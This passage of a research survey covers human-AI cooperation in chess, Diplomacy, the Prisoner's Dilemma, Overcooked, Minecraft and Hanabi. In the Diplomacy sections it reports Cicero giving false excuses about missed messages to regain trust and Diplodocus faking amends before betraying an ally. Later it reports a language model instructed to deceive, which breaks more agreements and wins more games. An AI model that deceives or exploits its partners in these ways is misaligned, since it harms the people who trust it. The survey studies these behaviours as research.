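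Better imitation models have since improved the prediction of chess players' moves in general more than search has. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), adding search to a newer imitation model raised its accuracy only from 55.7% to 55.9%. Maia-3, the model in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), reached 57.1% on the same kind of test without search and with less than a quarter as many parameters as the 2024 model.

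Search still seems to help predict the moves of the strongest players. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) trains a small network to adjust Maia-3's predictions using the chess engine Stockfish's evaluations of the 16 most likely moves. In fast games by players rated above 3000, this raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1%. Across both fast and slightly slower games, predictions improved by about 4% for players rated 2800–2900 and about 22% for those above 3000, measured by how much probability the model gives to the moves people made.

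The improvement was below 1% for players rated 2500–2800, but this is weak evidence that they calculate less. Carlson ran Stockfish only on the slower games in that range, a small minority. The figure also comes from only 105 people. Carlson removed bot accounts and accounts the website had flagged for breaking its rules, which together had made up most of the raw data at that level. Any remaining players who secretly used an engine would make engine evaluations look more useful for predicting people than they are.

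### The same trade in Diplomacy

For Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues had piKL look one turn ahead, considering up to 30 likely sets of orders per player that an imitation network proposed. With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted people's orders about as well as the imitation network did. Against six copies of that network, it scored about 20%, which is 1.4 times what the network itself would have scored.

With λ = 0.001, piKL gave up some accuracy for a higher score. It still predicted people about 6% better than the same kind of search without a penalty, and scored about 5% more. The penalty may help the score because the search also uses it to predict the other six players, and a plan that depends on their support is worth little if the prediction is wrong.

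The penalty's benefit to the score was less clear with more varied opponents. Jacob and colleagues filled all seven seats at random from a pool of eight agents, some that imitated people and some that searched for an equilibrium. piKL with λ = 0.001 averaged 32.9% and the best agent without a penalty averaged 31.3%, each with a standard error of 0.7 points. The imitation network averaged 7.9%. Most of the gain over imitation therefore came from search, and the penalty mainly kept the agent more human-like while it searched.

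Unlike in chess and Go, piKL didn't clearly predict human moves better than imitation alone at any λ. This may be because it searched only one turn ahead and evaluated the resulting positions with a network trained on a limited number of human games.

### Different assumptions about oneself and others

piKL uses the same λ for every player, which forces a compromise. A high λ predicts people well but makes the agent copy their mistakes, while a low λ makes the agent strong but credits everyone else with the same strength. In their 2022 paper, Bakhtin and colleagues removed this link. Their method, DiL-piKL, assumes that each of the other players may have any of several values of λ. The agent works out what such a mixture of players would do, then chooses its own move with a low λ.

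Their agent, Diplodocus, usually treats penalty values of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 as equally likely for the other players and uses 0.0001 for itself. On the first turn it uses higher values, including 0.01 for itself, so that its openings are as varied as people's. At 0.0001, the penalty barely affects the agent's own choice of move. By the formula above, a move that leads another by 0.0014 can make up for being a million times less likely to be played by a human. Human data therefore affects Diplodocus mainly through its predictions of other players and through its trained networks.

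An invented example shows what the mixture adds. Suppose people usually choose A over B by four to one, and the imitation network was trained on too few games to distinguish positions where A is slightly worse than B from those where A is disastrous. The table shows the probability each model assigns to A, the mistake.

| How much less A is worth than B | Imitation network | piKL with λ = 0.01 | Equal mixture of the four values |
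|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 80% | 78% | 54% |
| 0.01 | 80% | 60% | 34% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 0.02% | 15% |

The imitation network assigns the mistake the same probability even when it is disastrous. With a single λ of 0.01, the model assigns a disastrous mistake almost no probability. The mixture assigns serious mistakes a lower probability than minor ones but never rules them out, which is a more plausible description of a table with both beginners and experts.

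Diplodocus also differs in this way from BRBot, which Bakhtin and colleagues built as a best response to copies of the imitation network. In the bottom row of the table, BRBot would plan as if the other player made a disastrous mistake 80% of the time, and its plan could fail badly if a person saw the danger and avoided it. BRBot may also exploit quirks of the imitation network, as BR-BC may have done in Hanabi. An imitation agent, by contrast, would make the mistake itself.

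Diplodocus also used newly trained networks. Their training followed DORA's, but with DiL-piKL in place of the equilibrium calculation and with a fixed anchor policy, so the value network learned what positions are worth when the players continue sensibly but in a human-like way. Bakhtin and colleagues argue that this matters most in positions that need accurate defense. A network that learned values from a clone's play would rate the defender's position too low, because the clone blunders more than people do.

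The researchers trained two versions of the agent. Diplodocus-Low trained with λ values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with 0.01 and 0.1, so that Diplodocus-High stayed fairly close to the anchor even at its lower λ. To compare agents, they added each one to a pool of eight others and ran 1,000 games per agent, drawing all seven players in each game at random from the pool.

| Agent | Use of human data | Average score |
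|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | Penalty during training and play | 29% |
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty during training and play | 28% |
| DNVI-NPU | Starts from human games; human-trained proposals throughout training | 20% |
| BRBot | Best response to a clone | 18% |
| DNVI | Starts from human games | 15% |
| HedgeBot | Networks trained on human games, with unpenalized search | 14% |
| DORA | None | 13% |

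Each score has a standard error of about 1 point, so the two versions of Diplodocus are about equal and both are well ahead of the rest. All seven agents used the same network architecture, so differences in architecture can't explain the gap. But the pool may have favored Diplodocus. Five of the pool's eight agents used DiL-piKL, so the other players at the table often behaved much like Diplodocus's model of other players. BRBot was trained against pure imitators, and the pool contained none.

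Bakhtin and colleagues also followed several agents through training, measuring each one's score against six HedgeBots and its accuracy in predicting human moves. As training continued, DORA and DNVI moved away from human play and did far worse than Diplodocus-High on both score and prediction. Diplodocus-High improved its score considerably while its predictions stayed accurate. DNVI had started from the same kind of human data, so Diplodocus-High's advantage seems to come from applying the penalty throughout training.

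The two measurements aren't entirely independent, because HedgeBot's networks learned from human games. An agent that abandons human conventions will predict human moves less accurately and also coordinate worse with HedgeBots. The result therefore shows that an agent that drifts away from human play does worse among human-like players, not that it becomes worse at Diplomacy in general. When the other six players were DORAs, the agents built from human data did badly.

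The accuracy figures also describe the network that proposes moves, before the search uses a low λ to pick one. This network learned from the whole mixture of simulated players, so its accuracy is better evidence that it predicts partners well than that Diplodocus plays like a person. The moves Diplodocus plays may match people's less often. Bakhtin and colleagues ran a 200-game tournament to test whether accurate predictions and strong play against programs would carry over to games with people.

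## Diplomacy tournaments with human players

The tournament tested four agents, which were DORA, BRBot (the best response to an imitation network), and two versions of Diplodocus. Each agent played 50 of the 200 games, always with six of the 62 human participants and without messages. Both versions of Diplodocus scored nearly twice an even share, while DORA scored slightly less than an even share.

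### Diplodocus among six people

Players had five minutes per turn. To keep games to a few hours, Bakhtin and colleagues let each one end at random from game year 1909 on, with a 20% chance per year that rose to 40% in 1913. The participants knew these odds, and the agents had trained with them. The researchers paid people by the hour, not by result, so that nobody would earn more by colluding.

The researchers ranked everyone who had played at least five games by Elo rating, which adjusts for the strength of a player's opponents and the country they played. The model assumes that a player's expected share of the points is proportional to exp((r + b)/c), where r is the player's rating, b is the advantage of their country, and c is a constant set so that a 400-point difference corresponds to a tenfold difference in score. They estimated b as 59 for France and −43 for England, so a player with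 France should score about 1.8 times as much as an equally good player with England in the same game.

| Player | Elo rank (of 43) | Elo rating | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 181 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| Highest-rated person | 2 | 162 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 152 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 119 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | −20 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |
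| Lowest-rated person | 43 | −187 | 1% ± 1% | 7 |

The errors are standard errors. An even share of a game's points is 14.3%, but the four agents averaged about 22%, which left an average of about 13% for each person. DORA therefore did about as well as a typical participant.

Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the standard errors are too large to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people or clearly better than BRBot. Diplodocus-High led BRBot by 4 points, with a standard error of nearly 6 if we treat the averages as independent. Its lead over DORA was 14 points, with a standard error of 5. The tournament is good evidence that Diplodocus plays better with people than a pure self-play agent does, but it provides little evidence about the best way to use human data. BRBot came closer to Diplodocus here than it had in the pool of programs. The pool may have favored Diplodocus, but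 chance could also explain the difference.

The contractor also mistakenly ended roughly the first 80 games earlier than the rules specified, so people and agents had planned for longer games than they got. If the shortened games weren't evenly spread among the agents, they may have affected the comparison too.

### What three experts saw in the games

The three experts who judged the agents each read 28 anonymized tournament games, seven by each agent. No two experts read the same games.

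| Question | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent is strongest? | Diplodocus-Low | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-Low |
| Which is most human-like? | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-Low |
| Which would you most like to cooperate with? | Diplodocus-Low | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-Low |

Experts 2 and 3 each gave the same answer to all three questions. The three qualities may actually occur together, or each expert's general opinion of an agent may have influenced every answer.

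Expert 1 called Diplodocus-High "a boring human, but a human nonetheless", but also the agent they would least like to work with, because it seemed to be out for itself. The expert added that many great players of Diplomacy without talk are like this too. An agent can therefore be human-like and still be an unwelcome ally.

Expert 1 preferred Diplodocus-Low partly for its style and partly because they could predict fairly well what would make it change sides, which they noted a player might be able to exploit. Being predictable to humans helps both cooks in Overcooked, but in Diplomacy an ally who foresees a betrayal can attack first. Expert 1 would also have loved to play with DORA, because its weak play would raise their own chance of winning outright. A person may therefore welcome an agent in a mixed-motive game because it is easy to beat.

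The experts also noticed problems with adaptability. According to Expert 3, Diplodocus-High often kept proposing the same alliance after the other player had declined it. Expert 1 thought Diplodocus-Low had the opposite problem and reconsidered its alliances every turn, sometimes before they could bring any benefit.

The experts disagreed most about how strong Diplodocus-Low was. Expert 1 called it exceptional, but Expert 2 called it very weak because it often abandoned its own territory for questionable campaigns elsewhere. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop a later Meta agent, describes the same habit in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of surprising AI behavior. In one game, Diplodocus gave up all of England, which left it unable to build new units, but it later retook England and finished in a very strong position.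 Expert 2 may have seen games in which such gambles failed, but the agent's average of 26% suggests that they succeeded often enough.

BRBot shows that an agent can score well above an even share without cooperating well. Experts 2 and 3 rated its cooperation as poor. Expert 1 saw it signaling friendship to every other player at once, which gives none of them any information. Expert 2 thought it did best when its neighbors made serious mistakes, which fits its training against imitators.

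### Cicero and the link between words and moves

Diplodocus could communicate only through its orders. In 2022, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, introduced Cicero, a Meta agent that also negotiates in English. Cicero decides what to do with a planning program and uses a language model to talk about it:

1. An imitation model estimates what each player is likely to do, given the board and the conversation so far.
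2. A version of piKL shifts these estimates toward moves that benefit the player making them. If an ally has promised support but would gain a lot by attacking, Cicero allows for the attack.
3. Cicero chooses the move with the highest expected score against these predictions, with a small penalty for moves that don't fit what it has said. The penalty has a λ of 0.003, so a move 100 times less likely than another has to be worth only about 0.014 more.
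4. For the player it is talking to, Cicero picks the move that would help Cicero most, among those the player is likely to make or would benefit from.
5. The language model writes messages that fit the two planned moves. Filters then remove nonsense, messages that contradict the plan, and messages that would lower Cicero's expected score, for example by revealing an attack.

Cicero replans whenever it sends or receives a message. Its language model learned from nearly 13 million messages in about 40,000 human games. To teach it how words relate to plans, the researchers labeled each message with the moves that sender and recipient would probably have made if the conversation had ended there. They based these labels on games in which players seemed to be telling the truth. Experts checked unfiltered messages for 126 situations and judged 93% of Cicero's messages consistent with its plan, compared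 with 76% for a language model that had access to neither the plan nor the board.

In one test position, Cicero's moves depend on its partner's reply, even though the board is the same each time. Cicero, playing France, offers England a truce. If England agrees and asks for nothing more than the truce requires, Cicero estimates an 85% probability that England's fleet will withdraw, and it pulls back its own fleet and armies. If England refuses, Cicero attacks. If England agrees but asks Cicero to leave two provinces empty, Cicero withdraws its fleet and keeps its armies where they are.

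Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, each with six people and five-minute negotiation rounds. It averaged 25.8% of the points, 1.8 times an even one-seventh share, and ranked second among the 19 participants who played at least five games. The researchers point out that this is more than double the 12.4% that its 82 opponents averaged, but that comparison exaggerates Cicero's lead, because every point Cicero takes also lowers its opponents' average.

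Cicero sent about 130 messages per game, and no player's messages during play suggested that they thought it was a machine, though one player voiced a suspicion in a chat after a game. However, players couldn't see usernames, and nobody told them that an agent was in these games, although the website mentions AI research in general. The researchers suspect that time pressure also helped Cicero pass as human, since people in a hurry make some of the same mistakes. The result shows that Cicero's messages were human enough for people who weren't looking for a machine.

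### Cooperation or tactics

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested Cicero with people who knew they would face a machine. They ran 24 games with two to four people in each, and copies of Cicero played the remaining countries. Before each round of talks, the human players entered the moves they planned to make. They also marked whether each message they sent was true and whether each one they received was a lie, and guessed which opponents were machines.

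Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. Having several copies at the table may also have helped it, as it helped DORA when six copies faced one outsider. Still, Cicero averaged more supply centers than people did, whichever country it played. The gap was largest for Austria, at 7.9 to 1.0, and smallest for Italy, at 4.1 to 3.9.

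Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero no longer passes as human once people know such agents exist. They base this on an F-score, which combines how often players were right when they named an opponent as Cicero with how many of the Ciceros they found, and has a maximum of 1. The average rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end of the game. But about two thirds of a typical person's opponents were Cicero. If the score was calculated in the usual way, tossing a coin for each opponent would have scored about 0.57, and calling every opponent Cicero about 0.80. The rise may therefore mean that people learned to recognize Cicero, or only that they realized how many machines were playing.

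To test whether Cicero needs to communicate, the researchers also ran 180 games among seven copies of it, three of which could send messages. Depending on the game, those three sent normal messages, only messages about moves, or random messages from old games. Compared with random messages, the better of the other two options gained 0.2 supply centers, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. Cicero's tactics therefore appear to matter far more than its messages, at least among copies of itself. Messages may add little between copies, however, because each can already predict the others well from the board. A person might not cooperate at all with a player who sent random messages.

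The games with people provide more direct evidence. Wongkamjan and colleagues counted a player as persuaded if the player made a suggested move they had not planned before the talks.

| Who made the suggestion | Success with people | Success with Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| People | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

People were about twice as successful as Cicero at persuading other people, which supports the view that Cicero won mostly through tactics. But the players knew that machines were present, and may have ignored good suggestions from anyone they suspected was a machine. Cicero may have been more persuasive in the anonymous league.

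*Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024) also compares Cicero's tactics with its messages. Players received moves and messages from Cicero as advice, which they could ignore. Both novices and experienced players accepted advice about moves more often than advice about messages.

Cicero's score in the league is also close to the 27% that Diplodocus-High achieved without any talk. The two agents played with different people under different rules, so the similar scores don't show that talking added nothing. When people can talk, they can agree to stop whoever is ahead, so an agent may need some negotiating skill just to keep a tactical lead.

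### Honest messages and broken trust

People marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages to them as lies, but only 7.1% of the messages from other people. Yet Cicero seems to have broken its promises less often than people did. An automatic check for moves that contradicted a promise flagged 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to one another. The check is rough, since only about half of the cases it flagged were real contradictions. People were also poor at spotting lies, and caught only five of the 45 they told one another in these games.

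Zijlstra's account suggests how Cicero could keep its promises and still seem dishonest. When it planned to attack an ally, any honest message would have revealed the plan, so the filters rejected every candidate message and Cicero went silent. When it tried to resume cooperation with that player afterwards, it often apologized for not seeing their message in time and claimed it would otherwise have changed its orders. People often accepted this excuse, which Cicero had presumably learned from human games. Comparing promised moves with actual moves would miss both the silence and the false excuse.

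People also lied to Cicero more than to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues report rates of 3.7% and 0.6%, but they divide both counts by all the messages that people sent. Dividing by the number of messages sent to each kind of recipient gives about 5.3% and 2.0%. The researchers suggest that people lied to Cicero because they believed it doesn't hold grudges. If so, people may treat an agent that never retaliates worse than they would treat a person.

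### What a win leaves open

An agent's score in Diplomacy depends partly on whether people choose to work with it, since they can ally with somebody else or join the others against it. An Overcooked score can't measure this because the person is stuck with the agent. But agents that treat people very differently can still get the same Diplomacy score.

Suppose an agent and a person ally, and four players survive to the end. In one game the allies stay together and finish with 12 supply centers each, while the other two players have 5 each. In another game the agent betrays its ally late on and again finishes with 12, while the ally has 2 and the others have 10 each. Under the scoring rule that squares each player's centers, the results are:

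| | Agent's score | Ally's score |
|---|---|---|
| The alliance lasts | 43% | 43% |
| The agent betrays its ally | 41% | 1% |

A researcher who looked only at the agent's score would hardly notice the difference. Reporting the ally's score as well would reveal it.

Zijlstra experienced something like the second game. He was playing Austria when Diplodocus, as Italy, moved into one of his home centers. It then seemed to make amends by building two fleets, which are of limited use against a country with so little coast, and by repeatedly supporting his units when they didn't need it. Zijlstra took this as an offer to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, and Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack. Its signals worked because they followed human conventions for cooperation, which helped it to form an alliance and then to exploit it. We can't tell from one player's recollection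 how often this happened, and the rules allow betrayal, which good human players use too.

More recent research on Diplomacy has turned to general-purpose language models. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets these models negotiate and play without special training, and found that larger models did best. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compares how people and models negotiate. Such comparisons can show whether a model negotiates as people do, but they can't replace games in which people and models play together.

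In *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), people play with language models in a game based on Risk that is simpler than Diplomacy. Four players try to conquer secretly assigned regions and can make private, non-binding deals. Forty people played 82 games, each against three agents, and won 41.5% of them. A mix of agents playing from the same starting positions won 22.0%, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, won 44.6%. Gemini won about as often as people did but behaved differently as a partner. It kept 77.7% of its agreements, while people kept 65.4%, and it promised military support in about half of its deals, which people rarely did.

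In further games against only language models, O'Neill and colleagues instructed an agent to deceive others when necessary. The share of agreements it kept fell from 70.6% to 62.2%, and its win rate rose from 22.2% to 32.7% (p = .017). The agent won more often by becoming a less reliable partner, but human players might have punished it for this.

People can punish a betrayal only if they know who committed it. Players in both the Diplodocus tournament and Cicero's league were anonymous, so an agent could betray someone in one game and meet them in the next without being recognized. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that knowing other players' styles, and whom to trust, is an important part of Diplomacy. Zijlstra recalls that Cicero's excuse about the missed message worked well as long as Cicero didn't use it repeatedly on the same player. A series of games under fixed names would show whether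 people still want an agent as an ally after they have seen how it treats its allies.

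## Language-model and imitation-trained partners

Cicero imitated how people negotiate, but it chose its moves with a planner built for Diplomacy. General-purpose language models have no such planner and learn mainly by predicting human text, which includes many accounts of people taking turns, keeping promises and retaliating. A model could therefore learn human conventions without having played a game, yet still not follow them with a real partner.

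### GPT-4 in two repeated games

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) studied games in which two players each choose one of two options in each of ten rounds. It tested five language models from 2022 and 2023, of which GPT-4 did best overall. A program described the payoffs in words and added the result of each round to the text the model received. The model could learn about its partner only from this record.

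In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 8 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. The researchers paired GPT-4 with a program that defects in the first round and cooperates in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in all the others, which earned it 90 points and the program 10. If GPT-4 had cooperated in every round, it would have earned 72 and the program 82.

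Defecting was the right choice for GPT-4's own score, but only because the program never retaliates, whereas a person probably would. GPT-4 started cooperating again when the researchers told it that other players sometimes make mistakes.

GPT-4 did worse in a coordination game called the Battle of the Sexes. The players score only if they choose the same option, but each has a different favorite. A match gives 10 points to the player whose favorite it is and 7 to the other. People often settle on taking turns. GPT-4 chose its own favorite in every round when it played with a program that takes turns, so the two matched only half the time and GPT-4 earned 50 points. Taking turns would have earned each player 85.

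Poor prediction of the partner's choices doesn't explain this. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to forecast the program's next choice, its forecasts were correct from round 5 on. They then had GPT-4 forecast the program's choice before making its own and take the forecast into account, which they call social chain-of-thought prompting. With this prompt, GPT-4 began taking turns in round 5.

The prompt also changed how GPT-4 treated partners who don't take turns. The table shows what three simple partners earn over ten rounds, calculated from the match rates Akata and colleagues report.

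| Partner | Points with ordinary GPT-4 | Points when GPT-4 predicts first |
|---|---|---|
| Takes turns | 35 | 65 |
| Always chooses GPT-4's favorite | 70 | 70 |
| Always chooses its own favorite | 60 | 90 |

Prompting GPT-4 to predict first adds 30 points to the score of a partner who takes turns, but it adds just as many for a partner who never gives way. The prompt therefore seems to make GPT-4 more accommodating in general rather than more insistent on fair turns.

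Akata and colleagues then had 195 people play both games, either with ordinary GPT-4 or with the version that predicts first. In the Battle of the Sexes, people earned about 0.74 points more per round with the predicting version (p < .001), and the two players coordinated more often. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players cooperated with each other slightly more often with the predicting version (p = .01), but people's scores hardly differed (p = .64).

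People were also more likely to think the predicting version was human. The paper's confidence interval for this result doesn't contain the estimate and is identical to the interval for joint cooperation, so it is probably a copying error.

The higher scores in the Battle of the Sexes could mean that GPT-4 took turns with people or that it gave way to those who insisted on their favorite option, and the averages alone don't show which. Participants knew only that their partner might be human or artificial, but nobody played with another person, so the experiment also can't show whether GPT-4 was a better or worse partner than a person.

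In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), 234 people play the Prisoner's Dilemma with either a chatbot based on GPT-5.2 or another person, so the two kinds of partner can be compared. The games have no fixed last round, which gives players more reason to cooperate, and some include chat. GPT-4 played unforgivingly, but GPT-5.2 is much newer and may play differently. No comparable test of turn-taking between people and a current model seems to exist.

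### Language-model cooks

GPT-4's response time did not affect the score in these repeated games, but in Overcooked a cook who stops to think delays the team. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework*, tested language models in a harder version of the game, in which cooks make burgers to order. Beef can overcook, the team loses points when an order expires, and each step lasts a quarter of a second.

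The researchers first let language models choose every task in a kitchen with a single cook. Most small models chose quickly but badly, and models that reason at length chose too late. GPT-4o did best of the language models with 46 points, compared with 65 for a simple program with hand-written rules. The reasoning model o3-mini scored about −20.

The researchers' own agent, DPT-Agent, combines such a program with a language model:

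1. A finite-state machine, which is a set of rules linking each situation to a next task, keeps the cook working. A path-finding program turns each task into individual steps.
2. In the background, the language model reads the record of the game and writes a short description of the partner's habits and likely plans.
3. The model also reviews how the game is going and updates a set of written guidelines for the agent.
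4. Using these notes, the model writes short pieces of code that change the rules of the state machine. Until new code arrives, the machine continues with its current rules.

A slow answer then delays a change of plan but doesn't stop the cook from acting. At its highest reasoning setting, o3-mini took more than 30 seconds to answer, and a game with people lasts only about two minutes. Paired with simple rule-based partners, o3-mini at this setting scored −43 in ReAct, a standard framework that alternates reasoning and action, but 55 in DPT-Agent.

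For the test with people, Zhang and colleagues recruited 71 students and kept the data of 68. Each student played two games with each of four agents, in one of two kitchens. All four agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, because it answers in two or three seconds. The researchers also gave all four agents, including ReAct and Reflexion, a state machine. Reflexion is a framework in which the model reviews its own past results. The table shows average team scores and standard errors.

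| Agent | New Counter Circuit (36 people) | New Asymmetric Advantages (32 people) |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 99.0 ± 9.9 | 115.0 ± 9.3 |
| Reflexion | 97.8 ± 7.2 | 119.7 ± 10.5 |
| DPT-Agent without the description of the partner | 103.2 ± 7.1 | 152.0 ± 8.1 |
| DPT-Agent | 111.5 ± 5.4 | 160.6 ± 8.0 |

DPT-Agent clearly beat ReAct and Reflexion in the second kitchen. In the first, its lead over ReAct was 12.5 points, with a standard error of about 11 if we treat the averages as independent. Its lead in that kitchen had been almost 60 points with rule-based partners. The lead may have shrunk because ReAct now had a state machine too, or because people made up for ReAct's weaknesses in a way rule-based partners couldn't.

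Zhang and colleagues call the gain from describing the partner significant, but it was only 8 or 9 points in each kitchen, with standard errors of about 9 and 11. These averages are weak evidence that the agent did better by adapting to the individual.

No one was paired with the state machine alone, so we can't tell how much the language model contributed to the scores with people. It may have lowered them. In the single-cook kitchen, no combination of language model and framework matched the 65 points that the hand-written rules earned on their own. People could benefit from a partner that kept cooking even if it didn't judge them well.

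Designers can also avoid the delay by having the language model do its reasoning before the game. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a model writes a decision tree that the agent follows without consulting the model again. Twenty volunteers, nearly all of them new to Overcooked, played with the resulting agents. The researchers left a behavior-cloned agent out of this test because they regard it as a stand-in for people rather than a partner for them. Carroll and colleagues hadn't tested their clone with people either, so these studies provide little evidence about how well pure imitation works with a human partner in Overcooked.

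### An Assistant that has to infer the goal

In Overcooked, both cooks know what the team is supposed to make. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studied a harder situation, in which a person builds a house in Minecraft and the assistant has to infer the plan from what the person builds. The building area has 11 × 10 × 10 spaces and allows more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals.

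Laidlaw and colleagues treat this as an assistance game, in which both players receive the same reward but only the person knows what earns it. An action that brings the structure one block closer to the plan earns a point, and one that takes it further away loses a point. If θ is the plan and h is everything the assistant has seen so far, it can estimate the value of an immediate action *a* as

Σ<sub>θ</sub> p(θ | h) · R(s, a; θ),

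where p(θ | h) is the probability it gives to each plan and R is the reward for the action in situation *s* under that plan.

Suppose the assistant assigns a 70% probability that a wall block belongs in an empty space and 30% that the space should stay empty. Placing the block is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. If the first probability were 40%, placing the block would lose 0.2 points on average, so the assistant would do better to work elsewhere until the person's next moves make the plan clearer.

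Standard reinforcement learning failed at this task. Early in training, most blocks the assistant placed were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. One neural network learns to predict the plan and the person's next action, suggest actions for the assistant, and estimate future rewards. A tree search uses these predictions to compare possible continuations, and training moves the suggested actions toward the results of the search.

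The assistant needed a simulated person to practice with, so the researchers recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions. In half of these sessions, an experienced player helped without seeing the plan. The researchers used the recordings to build several models of human behavior, four of which appear below. Lower cross-entropy means the model better predicted what people did when building alone.

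| Human model | Cross-entropy | Share of the house built alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Behavior cloning | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75% |
| People | – | 80% |

The two models trained only for reward built too fast and predicted people badly. The clone predicted people best but built only half as much as they did, probably because small errors accumulated. piKL, the method from the Diplomacy research that combines imitation with search, predicted people almost as well as the clone and built at nearly a human pace. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore trained their final assistant with piKL.

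They compared it with an assistant trained by imitation, which first learned to predict the actions of simulated builders without seeing their plans, much as a language model learns to continue text. It then learned to copy the recorded actions of the experienced helper, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Neither step rewarded it for getting the house built.

In simulation, the piKL builder needed about 245 block placements and removals when it worked alone, 241 with the imitating assistant and 179 with AssistanceZero. The imitating assistant built about 3% of the house and AssistanceZero about 26%.

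Sixteen people then each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with each of the two assistants, and with an expert human helper. The order of these four rounds varied to balance out the effect of practice. With AssistanceZero, people placed and removed significantly fewer blocks than when they built alone (one-sided p < .05). They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert, and commented that the imitating assistant was no help at all.

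The count of placements and removals is a fair measure of building effort because it includes removing an assistant's mistakes. But it leaves out walking and the attention needed to check what the assistant does, so an assistant could save a person from handling many blocks and still be tiring to work with.

The result also doesn't show that imitation must fail, because the imitating assistant had only nine recorded sessions of expert help to copy, and more might have helped. AssistanceZero could practice in simulation throughout its training. Most of a helper's actions are movements, so an assistant that favors likely actions may walk around a lot and build little. Neither assistant was a language model, and Laidlaw and colleagues only sketch how their method could train one.

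### What human data teaches an agent

GPT-4's play suggests that an agent can learn a human convention from data without following it. GPT-4 could predict turn-taking but took turns only after the prompt was changed. Its willingness to forgive also depended on one remark about mistakes added to the prompt. Results from a single prompt therefore reflect the prompt as well as the model.

Language models depart from human play in different directions. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compares five small open models with recorded human games. When opponents changed during the game, people cooperated 28.5% of the time, while several models did so more than 80% of the time. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) reports that suitably calibrated models can reproduce average human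 behavior.

Conventions such as turn-taking and forgiveness depend on how a player responds to what the other has just done, so a model can match average human behavior without being a human-like partner.

AssistanceZero did learn one such response. If it built a wall too high and the person removed one or two of the extra blocks, it removed others. Nobody programmed this rule. The assistant probably learned it by practicing with a simulated builder shaped by human recordings, because a block removed in training was good evidence about the rest of the plan.

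The assistant adapts during play, and this depends on memory. In simulation, an AssistanceZero agent whose network had no memory of earlier steps made no net contribution to the house, while the full version built about a quarter of it. However, the assistant was adapting to the person's plan, which is different from adapting to how that person likes to work.

DPT-Agent's written notes come closer to describing an individual. In one game, its language model correctly identified a rule-based partner as specializing in beef and recommended that the agent handle the lettuce and bread. That partner could do only one job, but a person may switch jobs as soon as the agent takes over another.

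*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) compares how people and language models react when an opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma changes strategy. The ten human players adapted more slowly than the best language model but cooperated more in the long run. That sample is too small for a firm conclusion, and faster adaptation may only mean that the model exploits a change sooner.

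To test whether an assistant adapts to the person as well as the plan, researchers could ask two people with different building habits to build the same Minecraft house. One would finish each wall before starting the next, while the other would build the whole house layer by layer. An assistant that adapts to the individual should help them in different places, even after it has inferred what the house will look like.

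## What people say about their artificial partners

Most of the studies so far used ratings to supplement the score. Some researchers have instead focused on people's opinions of their partners, and found that people can strongly dislike an agent they score well with.

### Good scores with a disliked partner

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared two agents, Other-Play and SmartBot. Other-Play learned Hanabi with shuffled colors so that it could play with partners it had not trained with, while SmartBot follows hand-written rules. The researchers expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to prefer it.

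Twenty-nine people each played a practice game and then three games with each agent, without knowing which was which. The order varied between participants. After every game, they rated twelve statements, such as "I understand the agent's intentions", from 1 to 7. At the end, they answered eight questions comparing the two agents.

Scores did not differ significantly between the agents (p = .71), but people preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better and felt that it understood them better. They also considered it more reliable, a better player and better at understanding the game. Only the question about mental effort showed no clear difference. Comments suggest that Other-Play sometimes demanded little effort because people had given up on it. After it failed to act on several hints, one player complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". MIT's *Artificial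 intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, an article about the study, adds that people felt negatively about the agent even when the team did well.

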